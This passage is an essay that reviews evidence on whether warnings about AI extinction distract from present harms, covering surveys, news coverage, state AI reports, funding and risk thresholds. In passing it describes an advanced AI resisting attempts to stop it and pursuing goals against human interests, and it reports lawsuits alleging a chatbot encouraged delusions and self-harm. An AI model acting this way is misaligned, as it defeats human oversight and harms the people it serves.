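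*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, by the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), tested whether the public is distracted. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and opening paragraphs about existential risks. Others read five about immediate risks or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines, which were real, in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers.

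Depending on the experiment, participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised AI's rated capability of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people, ratings for immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how far those ratings moved among people who had read the existential headlines:

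| Rating of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happen (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests any distraction, and it didn't reappear when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the test with more people. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would probably look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted their results for this. After the adjustment, the first figure, +0.18, was the only one in the table clearly different from zero. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

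So a few frightening headlines don't seem to make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But participants could give every risk the top score, so their ratings can't show what happens when people have to choose between risks, as governments do when they set budgets. The experiments also tested a single set of five headlines, whereas real readers see such stories for months.

Most importantly, Hoes and Gilardi measured public concern, not funding or law. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that debating distant dangers doesn't automatically make people less alert to current ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, likewise treats the results as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

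Warnings about extinction may not even hold the public's attention very well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting mobilisation, and that people become more concerned about AI when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. Their tests of messages on members of the public supported this.

Fear of extinction has been in the news much more since then. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports a poll from that month in which 64% of about 2,300 people thought advanced AI was likely to threaten humanity's survival eventually. But 80% expected extensive job losses within five to ten years, so fear of extinction evidently hadn't replaced fear of unemployment. Critics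 have accused the pollster, Blue Rose Research, of asking leading questions about AI, so both figures may be too high.

### Where journalists and officials direct their attention

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analysed 12,385 articles about negative effects of AI, published by news outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. This period includes the warnings of 2023. Of the American articles, 37.3% covered socioeconomic or environmental harm, 31.1% covered malicious use, and 20.0% covered failures or dangers of the AI systems themselves. The last category includes ordinary unreliable software as well as AI takeovers, so takeovers must have accounted for less than 20%.

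Harm from the way people use AI, such as relying on it too much or in unsafe ways, was the least covered category across the six countries, at 9.3%. This category would include most harm from chatbots. But journalists wrote far more about inequality and misuse than about any danger that could include an AI takeover. The articles stop in October 2024, so they can't show whether the balance has changed since.

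American state governments have paid even less attention to speculative risks. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, studied the 18 reports that state AI committees had published and compared them with research papers on AI's risks:

| Risk | Research papers that mention it | State reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |
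| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 35% | 11% |
| More inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 40% | 44% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 70% | 61% |

The second row is the item on the list closest to the end of work, and only two reports mentioned it. No report discussed a hostile AI, so the punishing AI can't have taken space from harms to real people.

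The committees said more about AI's benefits than about its risks. Eleven of the 18 reports gave economic growth as a motive, and 19 of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's committee came from industry. In these reports, at least, hopes for the economy competed with near-term harms for attention much more than fear of extinction did.

US politics offers similar evidence. In October 2023, when AI extinction risk was often in the news, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that addressed bias, fraud and job losses. President Trump later rescinded it. Migineishvili and colleagues write that his administration saw such policies as barriers to innovation, an objection unrelated to superintelligence.

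*Brainrot* (2026) gives fairly ordinary reasons why companies and academics have neglected the risk that AI will make people addicted or less skilled. Companies prioritize risks that the law already covers and that affect their profits. Harm to someone's mental health is also harder to identify than a racist answer.

The evidence on funding is less complete. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after months of public argument about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, an increase from $114,000 a year to about $443,000. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. So funding didn't collapse, but these grants came too early to show a slow decline, and nobody knows how much the foundations would have given without the argument about extinction.

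The Future of Life Institute's $600 million is three times what the ten philanthropies promised in total. It took money away from work on present harms only if the donors would otherwise have funded that work. The same question applies to people's time. *Roko's Moral Life*, a personal newsletter, complains that warnings about the distant future have absorbed the efforts of idealistic young people who could be solving today's problems. A researcher can usually do only one job at once, so a trade-off between jobs is more believable than one between people's worries. Some of these researchers might otherwise have studied biased software, but others would probably have worked for the companies that make it.

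### When an unlikely disaster deserves attention

Huw Price, a philosopher and former director of a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, thinks Nature's editors ignored a basic rule of safety. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we should take it seriously. Emergency departments treat many people as possible heart attack patients, knowing that most will turn out to be fine, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than a false alarm.

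Price concludes that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction have a heavier burden of proof than those who want to investigate it. Leading AI researchers are on both sides, and he doesn't think *Nature* could have had the expertise to dismiss one side as fearmongers.

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI that might threaten the whole species, he suggests a limit at least as strict as the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

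But the rule needs some lower limit. A 1 in 100,000 chance of losing seven people means an expected loss of 0.00007 lives. A disaster that would kill eight billion people has the same expected loss if its probability is about 1 in 114 trillion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so without a limit we would have to take almost any story about the end of the world seriously.

Price recognises this as a form of Pascal's mugging, and replies that it isn't relevant to AI because the probabilities experts give for disaster are "very far from tiny". That is a fair answer for extinction, but not for the punishing AI, whose probability becomes tiny once one multiplies the probabilities of its conditions. People can therefore accept Price's rule and still ignore Roko's basilisk.

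We can also use the rule to decide which dangers to look into, but not how much to spend on them. Extra money might do very little to reduce even a real and enormous danger. Price himself recommends working on short-term and long-term risks together, partly because decisions made now about technology can limit people's later choices.

### How present harms could lead to a catastrophe

In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) argue that today's AI may make an existential catastrophe more likely. If it does, dealing with present harms could also reduce the long-term danger. They borrow the term "existential risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord, who uses it for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or leaves people less able to respond to one, even if it isn't one itself. War between great powers is the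 usual example, because it could lead the countries involved to use nuclear weapons or develop something worse.

AI could have a similar effect by changing who holds power. If two countries believe they are in a race to build the best AI, they may take fewer safety precautions, cooperate less and become more likely to fight. Technology companies can also become hard for governments to control. In 2021 Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site during a dispute over a law that would have made it pay for news. Facial recognition and other surveillance give governments more power over their citizens, which could make a dictatorship harder to remove.

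Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also discuss how AI affects information. A pandemic, for instance, would be harder to contain if people couldn't tell real health advice from fake. None of this requires superintelligence, or even AI more capable than the systems of 2022.

They call this a hypothesis and identify possible causes without estimating how much each adds to the danger. They also largely leave out the ways AI could make people safer. Still, they weaken the third premise of the distraction argument, because some policies would help with both kinds of risk. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, similarly argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The overlap is only partial, since a bank's fraud checks, for example, won't stop anyone from making a virus.

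Their argument also gives people who worry about extinction a reason to take Nature's editorial seriously. If talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race, and racing makes a catastrophe more likely, careless warnings about extinction could increase the risk they are meant to reduce.

### The two scenarios beside two present harms

The end of work and the punishing AI relate very differently to harms that people already report, though critics who call speculative scenarios a distraction often discuss them as a group. One such harm is dangerous behaviour by chatbots. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, ChatGPT encouraged delusions,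 gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

The other is fraud. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) lists scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual imagery among the harms already occurring, but adds that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

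| | End of work | Punishing AI | Dangerous chatbots | Fraud using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known mechanism | Yes for single trades, disputed for a whole economy | No, most critics think the threat fails | Yes, people act on bad advice or have delusions confirmed | Yes, criminals use AI to deceive people |
| Unproven conditions | Two large ones | Six | None in general, but the cause is disputed in particular cases | None |
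| Early signs | Much better results on freelance projects, some decline in jobs for beginners | None | Complaints and lawsuits | Reported incidents |
| Possible scale | Nearly everyone who depends on wages | People who knew of the AI and didn't do enough to help it | An unknown share of a very large number of users | Many people, but the data are poor |
| What people can do now | Monitor jobs and wages, plan other sources of income | Refuse to give in, avoid building such an AI | Test products, protect children, hold companies liable | Verify callers, secure payments, prosecute |

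The two conditions for the end of work concern what machines can do and how much they cost. Counting conditions is a crude way to compare scenarios, because one could split the first condition into hundreds, one for each kind of task. A more important difference is that people can observe progress towards both of these conditions, but not towards most of the basilisk's.

Present harms aren't completely certain either. The claims in the lawsuits are allegations, and even when a conversation is on record, it can be hard to tell whether the chatbot caused a death or the person would have died anyway. But the uncertainty is about how often the harm happens and who is responsible, not whether it could happen. Even rare failures can affect many people. A chatbot with a billion users that seriously harmed one in a million of them would harm 1,000 people.

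Judged only by scale, the end of work ranks above both present harms, because it could affect most adults in the world. Preparing for it doesn't have to come at the expense of people who are losing jobs now. Better unemployment insurance, for example, would help a translator whose clients have switched to AI, whether or not everyone else eventually loses their job too. A plan that pays people only once all work has disappeared would not help the translator, and a government that spent its time on such a plan would be an example of the distraction critics fear.

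The punishing AI scenario rates poorly on every row of the table. Explaining to frightened readers why the threat probably fails can reduce the harm the scenario causes now, and requires almost no resources. There is no good case for spending public money on it, and nothing in the state reports or the studies of news coverage suggests that it has received much.

Neither scenario represents long-term AI risk as a whole. Swoboda and colleagues describe two main ways in which AI might cause human extinction. In one, people misuse it or have an accident with it, for example by creating a deadly pathogen. An early sign of this danger came in 2022, when researchers showed that an AI designed to discover medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons. In the other, an advanced AI pursues goals that conflict with human interests and resists attempts to stop it. This is more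 speculative, but it doesn't require the AI to care what anyone did before it existed.

Refuting Roko's argument therefore doesn't show that either danger is small. Low unemployment doesn't show it either, because a pathogen could spread just as easily when most people have jobs.
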